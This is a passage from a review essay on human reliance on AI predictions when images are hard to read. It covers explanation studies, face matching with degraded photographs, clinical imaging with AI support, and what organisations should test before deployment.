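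The result for weak blur is encouraging but narrow. Every participant saw some kind of map, so the study can't show whether good maps reduced mistakes or distorted maps added them. Zhang and colleagues varied the blur and the map but not whether the label was correct, so they can't tell whether the maps helped people distinguish correct labels from wrong ones or just made them more likely to accept any label. A distorted map can also be accurate because, as they acknowledge, it shows what an ordinary network used in the blurred picture. If the network relied on the man to identify the fish, a user may want to know.

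Participants' comments help explain how they used the maps. One person who couldn't make out a weakly blurred building saw that the map highlighted the steeple and realised it was a church. The map showed them where to look, and they could then confirm the label themselves. Under strong blur, another described "flying a bit blind" and accepted the label because they had nothing better to go on. A third said a good map had marked the wrong thing, and changed their mind only after seeing the sharp picture.

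People can check a map only by looking at the region it marks, which becomes impossible as blur increases. The 2021 survey's pictures were well past the level of blur at which Zhang and colleagues found that maps stopped helping. Their strong setting leaves a pattern of eight stripes across a 1,000-pixel picture with about 27% of its contrast, according to the formula for Gaussian blur. The survey's 8-by-8 pictures couldn't show that pattern at all.

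A decision path stays readable when the image is blurred, so people can find it convincing without checking anything. It also contains less information than it seems to. A finished tree has exactly one route to each class, so "Animal, Mammal, Cat" appears every time the model predicts "cat", whether the picture shows a cat or a truck. Anyone who knows that cats are mammals could write the path from the label alone.

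A path can still help, either through a low probability at one of its steps or by reminding people to make a check that the picture still allows. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time when it predicts "cat", and the blur is mild enough for a person to judge whether the thing looks like an animal. If it looks like one on 90% of the pictures where the label is right and on 50% where the label is wrong, then

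- when it looks like an animal, the chance that the label is right rises to 0.54/(0.54 + 0.20), or 73%
- when it doesn't, the chance falls to 0.06/(0.06 + 0.20), or 23%.

If the picture is unreadable, the person learns nothing from the comparison and the chance stays at 60%, however sensible the path sounds. (The figures are invented.) So if paths persuade people who can't check them, people shown a path should follow more wrong labels under heavier blur than people shown only the label. None of these experiments tested that.

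### Separate opinions and written reasons

Recent systems can explain their predictions in fluent sentences, which are as readable as a decision path and much more varied. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations on 240 people with experience buying or assessing used cars. Each person looked at 16 listings, with photographs and technical details, and decided whether the asking price was reasonable or too high. Advice from OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was right on 75% of the listings.

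The researchers also had the model assess each car from the photographs alone and from the technical details alone. Some participants saw only the overall advice, while others also saw the two separate assessments. Half of each group also got written explanations. The share of correct decisions, which the researchers call appropriate reliance, rose from 61.8% with the overall advice alone to 66.9% with the separate assessments and explanations added.

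| Display | Correct advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall advice only | 67.8% | 56.2% | 61.8% |
| With separate opinions | 72.1% | 63.8% | 63.1% |
| With explanation | 71.8% | 60.0% | 63.9% |
| With both | 77.4% | 64.6% | 66.9% |

The gap between how often people followed correct predictions and how often they followed incorrect ones was 11.6 points at the start and 12.8 points with everything on screen, so people had hardly become better at telling them apart. They mostly followed the model more, and since it was usually right, they made more correct decisions. Someone who followed every prediction would have scored 75%. The same changes in behaviour would not have improved decisions with a model that was right about 47% of the time, and would have made them worse with a less accurate one.

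The evidence is firmer for the separate opinions than for the written explanations. Separate opinions significantly raised the following of both correct and wrong advice. Explanations clearly raised the following of correct advice, while the rise for wrong advice was small enough to be chance. That could be a hint of better discrimination, but the two rises didn't differ significantly, and only a quarter of the decisions involved wrong advice. (The design was concurrent, so all these figures measure agreement rather than reliance.)

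When the two separate opinions agreed, showing them led people to follow correct advice more often (80.0% of the time, up from 70.8%) but reject wrong advice less often (25.0%, down from 37.5%). When the opinions disagreed, showing them changed almost nothing. People treated agreement as confirmation, even though Mishra and colleagues had chosen the listings so that the overall advice was right 75% of the time whether or not the opinions agreed. Both opinions came from the same model, so they could easily share the same mistake. In a real system, disagreement may well predict errors, and people might learn to use it if they got feedback, which these participants did not.

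Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *AI Knows Best?*, found persuasion in a task from education. They asked 47 trained tutors and 48 other people to judge whether a tutor's praise for a student was effective, with labels from GPT-4, by then an old model, that were right 80% of the time. Some labels came with a written reason and some with the relevant words highlighted. The table compares the bare label with the written reason:

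| | Tutors, label only | Tutors, written reason | Others, label only | Others, written reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with wrong labels | 66.0% | 75.0% | 75.5% | 79.7% |
| Rejected correct labels | 20.6% | 15.6% | 13.4% | 11.5% |
| Accuracy | 70.3% | 72.6% | 74.2% | 74.8% |
| Seconds per judgement | 5.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 11.9 |

Written reasons made people significantly more likely to accept wrong labels and less likely to reject correct ones. These changes partly offset each other, so it isn't surprising that the effect on accuracy wasn't significant. For tutors, rejecting fewer correct labels raised accuracy by about 4 points, while accepting more wrong ones lowered it by about 2. Highlighting had no significant effect on either kind of mistake, though it added about as much time as the written reasons did.

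Chen and colleagues count every agreement with a wrong label as over-reliance. This overstates how much the AI misled people, because both groups made the same mistakes on a little over half of those items without any AI. The tutors followed the AI less than the other participants and ended up less accurate, but they had been no better at the task unaided (69.6% against 71.4%). They may have been confident in an expertise that didn't help them on this task.

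### What the studies show together

Because single experiments with a few dozen people per group can easily mislead, Haag (2026) combined 27 articles on classification tasks in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*. People were more accurate with AI support that included explanations than with no support. But explanations added only a small gain over AI advice alone, in a comparison covering 7,706 participants. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains, so the true average may be smaller still. The type of explanation made no significant difference, whether it marked important features, gave similar examples or described what would have changed the prediction.

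A small average effect could mean that explanations rarely matter, or that they help in some settings and harm in others. The dog and lorikeet results suggest the second, and so does a reanalysis by Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*. They took 74 studies from an earlier review, which had found that people and AI together usually do worse than the better of the two alone, and checked which studies told participants the correct answer after each case.

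Only 10 of the 74 had any such feedback. With explanations but no feedback, the combination scored 0.31 standard deviations below the better partner. With both, it scored 0.30 above, although the uncertainty range includes zero. Without explanations, feedback made no clear difference. Berger and colleagues suggest that people need feedback to learn how often an explanation that sounds right is right.

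Combining explanations with feedback is promising, but the evidence is thin. Only 24 results cover explanations with feedback, against 148 without it, and none of the studies assigned feedback at random. Researchers who provide feedback may also choose easier tasks or more useful explanations. The difference between the two groups of studies remained when Berger and colleagues allowed for other study features one at a time, but an experiment would be much more convincing.

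### Where explanations have the best chance

Fok and Weld argue that explanations are useful when they let a person verify the answer, which could be true even if explanations don't help on average. Most of the explanations in these experiments didn't allow this. A saliency map on a face doesn't let a person check the predicted age, and GPT-5.1's reasons for calling a car overpriced described how it had reached that conclusion but offered little that a buyer could test. On this account, the results were disappointing because the explanations were the wrong sort, and researchers should design explanations that help people verify answers.

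Some evidence suggests that explanations help when people can check them. The lorikeet photographs gave people something they could quickly compare with the picture. Xu and colleagues found that suggestions helped when they pointed to a checkable passage in a long story. Mishra and colleagues mention an earlier experiment in which inconsistencies within an explanation led people to rely less on incorrect answers in particular. In each case, the explanation gave people evidence that tended to look different when the answer was wrong.

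Verification also has to be worth the effort. Checking an answer pays when

cost of checking < chance that the model is wrong × share of its mistakes that the check catches × harm from a mistake

If a model is wrong 20% of the time, people catch half of its mistakes by checking, and a mistake takes a minute to fix, checking is worthwhile only if it takes less than six seconds. An explanation can help by making checking faster or by helping people catch more mistakes. In the tutoring study, the written reasons took four to five extra seconds to read, but people caught fewer of the model's mistakes with them than without, so reading them to find errors wasn't worth any extra time. When a picture is unreadable, people catch close to none of the mistakes, so no explanation of the model's reasoning can make checking worthwhile.

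Explanations are most likely to help when a problem is slow to solve but an answer is quick to check. Identifying an object in a noisy image fits this fairly well, as long as part of the object is visible. But people who see the label "bicycle" already know to look for wheels, so an explanation adds little. It could add more when people don't know what to look for, as with dog breeds, if it named the feature that distinguishes the two likely breeds instead of showing pictures of three other dogs.

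Training should matter too. Most participants in these studies had a few minutes of instruction and no reason to remember it. Someone who works with the same system every day can learn which explanations tend to go with its mistakes. Technical knowledge alone may not be enough. Among the eleven researchers in Nguyen and colleagues' study, those who used Grad-CAM maps were right only 68% of the time.

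An explanation may be more useful for examining a model than for deciding whether to follow a particular prediction. Alqaraawi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a classifier to tell wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Once people saw what the classifier was using, they rightly trusted it less. The apartment-price researchers used their own clear model in much the same way. They saw that it put a very high value on bathrooms, and used this to invent an apartment that would make it fail. Participants who had the same figures on screen while pricing one apartment after another mostly missed the problem.

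## What the results imply for medicine, identity checks and other high-stakes work

A doctor who reads a poor X-ray with a model's prediction beside it has to decide whether to follow the prediction, much like a participant in a blurred-image survey. But the doctor has different training, sees different cases and has more at stake, and these differences affect which survey results apply to doctors.

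### How this work differs from a blurred-image survey

Professionals may need as much protection from a model's mistakes as people recruited online, because they often work on images that even experienced people misread. The participants in the noisy-image experiments had a lifetime of practice at recognising dogs and chairs. Kokje, Lermer and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, note that people who compare unfamiliar faces commonly get 10 to 20% of pairs wrong in ideal conditions, even if they do it for a living.

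The cases that matter most are also much rarer at work. Suppose one traveller in 1,000 uses someone else's passport, and a face-recognition system flags 95% of these impostors and 1% of honest travellers. Among 100,000 travellers, it flags 95 impostors and 999 honest people. The system is right about 99% of travellers but only 9% of those it flags. It also passes five impostors, so an officer who checks 480 travellers a day would meet a wrong "match" about once every eight working weeks. (The figures are invented.)

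Rare cases take too long to appear naturally, so experimenters make them more common. In *Performance of an artificial intelligence–based software in detecting pneumothorax*, researchers gave each doctor a set of chest X-rays with a higher proportion of collapsed lungs than the study's full collection. An officer checking identities may stop looking for mistakes after a month without seeing one, while participants who have just caught two have a reason to keep looking. Kokje and Lermer's group tested part of this by varying how often two photographs showed different people. This changed which answer participants leaned towards but didn't affect their accuracy.

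Some mistakes also do more harm than others. Missing a melanoma is usually far worse than removing a harmless mole, so a dermatologist may be right to override a prediction of "harmless" that is probably correct.

The participants at Irvine saw the correct class after every picture, but a radiologist may hear about a missed fracture weeks later or never. A border officer soon finds out about an honest traveller they wrongly stopped, but seldom about an impostor they let through. This one-sided feedback could teach officers to trust the model's "match" more than they should.

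Professionals often work under time pressure, which lowers accuracy at matching faces, but they can sometimes get a better image. An officer can ask a traveller to face the camera again, and a doctor can order another scan, though surveillance video of a past event can't be retaken. In the collapsed-lung study, CT scans of the same patients provided the correct answers. When a better image is available, getting it may improve accuracy more than any change to how the prediction appears.

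### Comparing faces with a system's advice

Deciding whether two photographs show the same person is probably the real task closest to a blurred-image survey. People often can't tell, a system may do better, and someone acts on the answer. Carragher and Hancock (2022) found that people working with a simulated face-recognition system overruled many of its correct decisions and missed its errors, and concluded that the person limited the team's accuracy.

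*Human Response to Decision Support in Face Matching* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) tested whether people can tell good advice from bad when faces are hard to compare. The researchers recruited 320 people online, and each judged 30 pairs of faces. Most participants answered first, then saw a system's suggestion with a similarity score and could change their answer. Half the participants got normal pairs, and half got pairs that people in an earlier test had found harder. To control the system's accuracy, the researchers reversed some of its scores so that it was right on 95%, 50% or 5% of pairs.

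| Pairs | System's accuracy | People before advice | People after advice | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 95% | 71% | 80% | +9 points |
| Normal | 50% | 69% | 66% | −3 points |
| Normal | 5% | 64% | 61% | −3 points |
| Hard | 95% | 58% | 65% | +7 points |
| Hard | 50% | 55% | 56% | +1 point |
| Hard | 5% | 54% | 38% | −16 points |

Harder face pairs made people worse at judging the systems' advice as well as the faces. People mostly ignored the terrible system on normal pairs, but on hard pairs it hurt their performance more than twice as much as the excellent system helped it. People who judged normal pairs also rated the more accurate systems as more useful, while people who judged hard pairs rated all the systems about the same.

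Each row covers only 20 people, so most of the changes could be noise, though a 16-point fall is less likely to be. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues suggest that people projected their own difficulty onto the system. The choice of pairs may also have contributed. In 24 of the 30 hard pairs, both photographs showed the same person but people had struggled to see it. The reversed system mostly answered "different people" for these pairs, and many of them must have looked that way.

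An organisation could unknowingly buy a system that has excellent average accuracy but is wrong 19 times in 20 on one kind of image. These results suggest that people may not notice the errors if that kind of image is also hard for them.

The researchers gave other participants the 95% system, then the 50% system, then the 5% one. On normal pairs, advice lowered accuracy by 4 points when nobody mentioned the changes, and by 1 point when a message announced each new system without saying whether it was better. The difference is too small to establish with groups of 20, but the message takes almost no effort to add.

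In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making*, Pearson, Dror and colleagues (2026) were more optimistic and inferred that people used guidance strategically. They asked 295 people whether each of 80 faces was real or computer-generated, and gave them guidance that was wrong for half the faces. On average, people agreed with the guidance 30.3 of the 40 times it was correct and 17.3 of the 40 times it was wrong.

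Someone who ignores guidance completely will still agree with it more often when it is right. People in an earlier study had no guidance and were right about 67% of the time. At that accuracy, ignoring the guidance would produce 26.8 agreements with correct guidance and 13.2 with wrong guidance. Compared with those figures, the guidance seems to have added about 3.5 agreements when it was right and 4.1 when it was wrong, so there is no sign that people could tell which guidance to follow.

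Half of the participants thought the guidance came from an AI and half thought it came from people, and the two groups followed it about equally often. In the AI group, people with more positive attitudes to AI were worse at telling real faces from generated ones. Pearson and colleagues found no such link in the human-guidance group and suggest that AI guidance may be uniquely able to create bias. But a link that is significant in one group and not in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ, so this is weak evidence that AI guidance has a unique effect.

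### When the advice appears

If people can't judge advice well, an organisation might try showing it later or less often. Kokje and colleagues tested this in three experiments with clear photographs and predictions that were right 92.5% of the time.

In the first experiment, people could press a key to see a prediction, and they did so on about a quarter of pairs. When the prediction was right, they did slightly worse than people who always saw it. They did somewhat better when it was wrong, although that difference could be due to chance. In the second experiment, 77 people always saw a prediction and could ask for a similarity score. They agreed with the AI less after asking for the score, including when the AI was right. They asked for it 19.9% of the time when the prediction was wrong and 12.0% when it was right, so a request was weak evidence that the prediction was wrong.

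In the third experiment, 86 people tried both a permanent display and a selective one. With the selective display, they answered alone and saw the prediction only if it contradicted them. Kokje and colleagues conclude from the three experiments that delayed advice can reduce over-reliance, but at the cost of making people reject more correct advice. The published shares from the third experiment, put here as numbers per 1,000 answers, give a more complicated picture:

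| | Prediction always shown | Prediction shown only after a disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected a correct prediction | 56 | 40 |
| Gave the same answer as a wrong prediction | 21 | 28 |
| Correct final answers | 923 | 932 |

Over all pairs, selective advice led people to reject fewer correct predictions than permanent advice did, and their answers matched more of the wrong ones. This is the reverse of the general conclusion, which is based only on the cases where people saw advice. The selective display showed advice only after people disagreed with the prediction, and the same shares imply that they then switched to 59% of the correct predictions and 16% of the wrong ones. With the permanent display, people agreed with 94% of the correct predictions, but they would have given most of those answers anyway.

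A switch rate of 59% for correct predictions and 16% for wrong ones is good discrimination. The weakness of selective advice is elsewhere. Of the 28 answers that matched a wrong prediction, people had given 19 before seeing any advice. The system had made the same mistake, so no warning appeared and nobody looked again. A hospital that calls in a second reader only when a doctor and the AI disagree would miss shared mistakes for the same reason. (Only nine of the 120 pairs had a wrong prediction, so other faces might give a different balance.)

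### What low resolution does to the reader and the system

In *Peepers & Pixels*, Merino, Pangelinan and colleagues (2025) asked 100 untrained students and university employees to compare a sharp photograph of a face with one that had lost detail because the researchers had shrunk it and enlarged it again. The researchers used the face recognition system ArcFace to pick difficult pairs, which showed either lookalikes or one person in dissimilar photographs. They then tested ArcFace on the degraded versions.

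| Pixels between the pupils | People correct | People's certainty | ArcFace correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 66.2% | 79.3% | 96.9% |
| 20 | 63.5% | 78.5% | 98.4% |
| 15 | 58.3% | 78.0% | 100% |
| 10 | 50.7% | 77.0% | 95.3% |
| 5 | 35.9% | 70.7% | 26.6% |

(Certainty is 100% if everyone answers a firm yes or no, and 0% if everyone is unsure. People probably score below 50% at the lowest resolution partly because "unsure" appears to count as a wrong answer.)

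As resolution fell, people's accuracy declined gradually, while the system's barely changed at first and then dropped sharply. At 10 pixels, the system wrongly matched 2 of the 32 pairs that showed different people. At 5 pixels, it wrongly matched 21, using a threshold that normally allows about one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

A person who is close to guessing should therefore follow the system when the eyes are 10 pixels apart, but at 5 pixels nobody should act on the person's answer or the system's. People can't easily tell these cases apart, since their certainty fell by only about six points and they spent less time on the worst images than on the best ones (4.5 seconds, against 5.8). Software can count the pixels between the eyes before anyone sees a prediction, and that count is a much better basis for deciding whether to use the system.

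The right resolution cut-off depends on the system and the camera. Merino and colleagues shrank well-lit, front-facing police photographs. Surveillance images often add blur, bad light and awkward angles, so a system may fail on them at higher resolutions than on the police photographs. They quote forensic guidance that systems typically work better with 64 to 128 pixels between the eyes.

Merino and colleagues also describe the first publicly reported wrongful arrest after a false face-recognition match, using court documents from *Williams v. City of Detroit*. One of them, Michael King, was an expert witness in the case. A surveillance camera had recorded a theft. The images had been assessed as poor quality, but the police submitted one to the face-recognition system. Two algorithms searched about 49 million photographs and returned 243 candidates each. An expired driving-licence photograph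 of Williams came ninth on one list. Neither list included his current licence photograph, which was also in the database. An analyst examined the candidates and reported several features that Williams shared with the man in the surveillance image.

That comparison did not independently confirm the match, because the algorithms had just picked the 486 closest faces out of 49 million, and almost any of those would share several features with a poor image. The absence of Williams's current photograph was arguably better evidence, and it counted against a match.

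### Clinicians reading images with AI

In Küper and colleagues' *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* (2025), dermatologists' accuracy rose by only one percentage point after they saw an AI's advice. The 223 participants, who had about 15 years of experience on average, each classified 24 images of skin lesions before and after seeing the advice, which was right on 19 of the images.

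Dermatologists switched in 139 of the 1,384 cases (10%) where their first answer was wrong and the AI was right. They gave up a correct first answer in 82 of the 569 cases (14%) where the AI was wrong. So they weren't more willing to change their answer when it would help than when it would hurt. These counts imply that they were right about 64% of the time on their own and would have been right 79% of the time by copying the AI.

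Liu (2026), in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, reanalysed these data as part of a proposed stress test that compares people's accuracy before and after they see wrong advice. The dermatologists' accuracy fell from 51.0% to 43.9%. In a similar study where non-experts assigned paintings to art periods, accuracy fell from 51.2% to 34.0%.

The dermatologists ignored most advice of any kind, so their resistance to wrong advice does not show that expertise protected them. They accepted only 10% of useful corrections, compared with 31% in the art study, though Liu treats the comparison between the two studies as purely descriptive. In the art study, people who did better when the AI was wrong tended to do worse when it was right (a correlation of −0.42). A good score on wrong advice may therefore only mean that someone is ignoring the AI.

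Less experienced readers may gain more from AI. In *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography*, a study from Singapore, AI raised the share of cancers caught by junior residents from 56.9% to 61.6%, and by senior residents from 55.4% to 64.1%. The consultants' share rose from 68.5% to 70.5%, which could be chance. The margin of error for consultants also includes a gain as large as that of the junior residents, so the study doesn't establish that experts benefit less. Even without AI, the consultants caught a larger share of cancers than either group of residents with it.

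In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025) tested AI explanations with 94 radiographers and students. Participants looked for injuries on X-rays of arms and hands, first without help, then with a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI, and then with the AI's diagnosis and confidence. The feedback generally made them more accurate, except when the AI was wrong or when students looked at X-rays with an injury. So the heatmaps don't seem to have protected people from the AI's mistakes.

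The AI, which dates from 2021 or earlier, had performed well on its developers' test images but was right on only 12 of the 21 X-ray examinations from a hospital. Twelve of the 21 had no injury, so a system that labelled every examination normal would have scored the same.

*An inherently interpretable AI model improves screening speed and accuracy* used a better design for measuring what an explanation adds. Ophthalmologists looked for diabetic eye disease unaided, then with the AI's label and confidence, and then with boxes around the regions that most influenced the AI. The reported benefits are based on only six doctors, three of whom co-wrote the paper.

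These studies changed what clinicians saw on the screen, but not how readable the image was. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology*, a review of 21 studies, found that AI working alone did worse on subtle findings and lower-quality images, and that AI helped people most consistently as a supervised second reader. But only one of the studies was a randomised trial, and none measured whether patients fared better. The face-matching results are therefore still the best available guide to what happens when a clinician can't read an image well, although they come from a different task and mostly untrained people.

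### What a human check adds

Organisations often justify a system by pointing out that a person confirms its output. The value of that confirmation depends on how differently the person responds to right and wrong predictions. If odds are the chance that a prediction is right divided by the chance that it is wrong, then

odds after the person agrees = odds before × *P*(agrees | prediction right) / *P*(agrees | prediction wrong)

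When the person agrees just as often with wrong predictions as with right ones, the last fraction is 1 and the check adds nothing.

For the clear photographs in Kokje and colleagues' study, people's unaided first answers were a useful check on the model's predictions. They matched 89% of the right predictions and 26% of the wrong ones, a ratio of about 3.5, so agreement raises the chance that a prediction is right from 92.5% to 97.7%.

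Merino and colleagues' figures give a rough idea of how this value falls with resolution. At 5 pixels, people answered "same person" for 29.0% of matching pairs. They were wrong or unsure on 57.3% of non-matching pairs. Their certainty scores imply that at most 28.4% of all answers for non-matching pairs were "unsure", so at least 28.9% were "same person". The "same person" rate for matching pairs divided by the rate for non-matching pairs is therefore no higher than about 1. By the same method, this ratio is between 1 and 2.2 at 10 pixels, and between 2 and 6 at 30 pixels.

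Suppose a system's candidate has a 10% chance of being the right person. If someone examines a 30-pixel image and agrees, the chance rises to between 18% and 40%, but if the image is 5 pixels, it stays at 10% or falls. The second confirmation under the European rule for remote biometric matches wouldn't raise it either, because agreement based on a 5-pixel image adds no evidence that the match is right.

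A convincing explanation can't make up for a reviewer's inability to read the image. If it persuades such reviewers to accept 90% of predictions instead of 60%, they may still accept right and wrong predictions at the same rate, but anyone reading the records would see that a person had confirmed 90% of them. The explanation comes from the same model and image as the prediction, so it isn't a second source of evidence unless the reviewer can check it against something.

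Defenders of human review can reply that reviewers have evidence besides the image. A doctor knows the patient's symptoms and earlier scans, and a detective can check an alibi. This evidence can be very strong because it doesn't depend on the image. But Merino and colleagues say that in the known wrongful arrests, police often skipped steps that could have cleared the suspect, such as checking alibis.

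But case information can also distort how people see an image. Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, asked 149 people to compare faces from real surveillance images with three candidates, all presumably innocent. In one task, the researchers randomly described one candidate as having committed similar crimes, another as having been in prison at the time, and the third as having served in the military. Of the people who picked someone, 51% picked the man with the record. Another 26% picked the man who had been in prison and couldn't have done it. (Many participants failed a memory check, so some had probably missed that detail.)

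In the other task, each candidate had a random confidence score from the system. People rated the high-scoring face as more similar but were no more likely to pick it. The two tasks differed in the race of the faces as well as the information shown, so the study can't establish that biographies mislead people more than scores do.

Stewart and Kukucka would withhold irrelevant biographical details from whoever compares the faces, partly to avoid counting the same evidence twice. If a suspect's criminal record makes his face look more familiar, and a detective then treats the record as further evidence alongside the "match", the record counts twice. An alibi still matters, but the detective should weigh it separately. Doctors can't always divide the work like this, but they could write down what they see in an image before reading the rest of the file.

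A reader may also know the system's typical errors. This knowledge is valuable, but people need feedback to gain it, and the participants in Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues' study didn't gain it from 30 hard pairs.

The strongest part of the reply is that a person can refuse to decide, but people often don't. Every participant in Stewart and Kukucka's study could answer "none of them", yet 74% picked an innocent man in the task with scores and 57% did in the task with biographies. Merino and colleagues' participants could answer "unsure", but did so at most 29% of the time at 5 pixels. In the Williams case, the police had a poor rating for the image and searched with it anyway. People who can decline seem to also need a rule for when to do so.

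### What to require before deployment

An evaluator should first ask for results on the organisation's own images, broken down by image quality. The system in Rainey and colleagues' study would have seemed to work well on its developers' test set. The results should cover the people alone, the system alone and the two together, because each can fail at a different point.

The organisation also needs enough test cases at each level of image quality. ArcFace made no mistakes on the 64 pairs at 15 pixels, but its true error rate there could still be nearly 5%, based on a common statistical rule that puts the upper limit at about 3/*n* after *n* cases without an error. To show that the rate is below one in 1,000 at that quality, the organisation would need about 3,000 pairs in a row without a mistake.

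The next requirement is to report results separately for correct and wrong advice, with the underlying counts and the answers people gave before seeing the advice. Those first answers matter because some cases are harder than others. Liu reanalysed a trip-planning study in which accuracy on cases with wrong advice ranged from 21% to 72% across six versions of the task. On average, the advice had lowered accuracy by less than two points, so most of that variation existed before anyone saw the advice. Liu also recommends reporting how people do when the AI is right, so that a display doesn't score well just because it discourages people from using the system.

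Since wrong predictions are rare in daily work, an organisation may have to add test cases. Stewart and Kukucka suggest that candidate lists include the faces of people who couldn't have committed the crime, such as those who had already died. If an analyst picks one, the organisation knows immediately that it was a mistake. They also suggest hiding the system's scores until the analyst has recorded a decision, and having a colleague check the case without knowing that decision.

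A system can also get worse after people have learned to depend on it, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner. Liu reanalysed a chess experiment in which an AI's advice went from 80% good to 20% good without any comparable change in people's own first choices. The share of good final moves fell from 69.6% to 20.8% over the next five trials, then recovered to 32.8% over the following five. Liu's measure of resilience is the average share of earlier performance that people keep:

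(20.8/69.6 + 32.8/69.6) / 2 ≈ 38.5%

An evaluator can run the same test with a planned drop in quality and record how long people take to notice. Training records are a poor substitute for this test, because in another study that Liu reanalysed, a tutorial made people better at estimating their own performance but no better at handling wrong advice.

Finally, the organisation needs a procedure for images that nobody can read. In an invented example, 10% of images are unreadable, and people who use the system get 60% of those wrong, compared with 5% of the rest. The overall error rate is 10.5%, and the unreadable images account for more than half of the errors. If people set those images aside, their error rate on the remaining images would be 5%, but someone would need the time and authority to deal with the unreadable ones.

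Software should set aside images that fall below a quality threshold from the tests before a prediction can influence anyone. The person reading the images should be able to set aside more. Each of these cases then needs a better image, other evidence or a recorded decision to stop. The evaluator should ask how many cases were set aside, how long they waited and what happened to them. If managers count these cases against the staff who set them aside, few people will do it.
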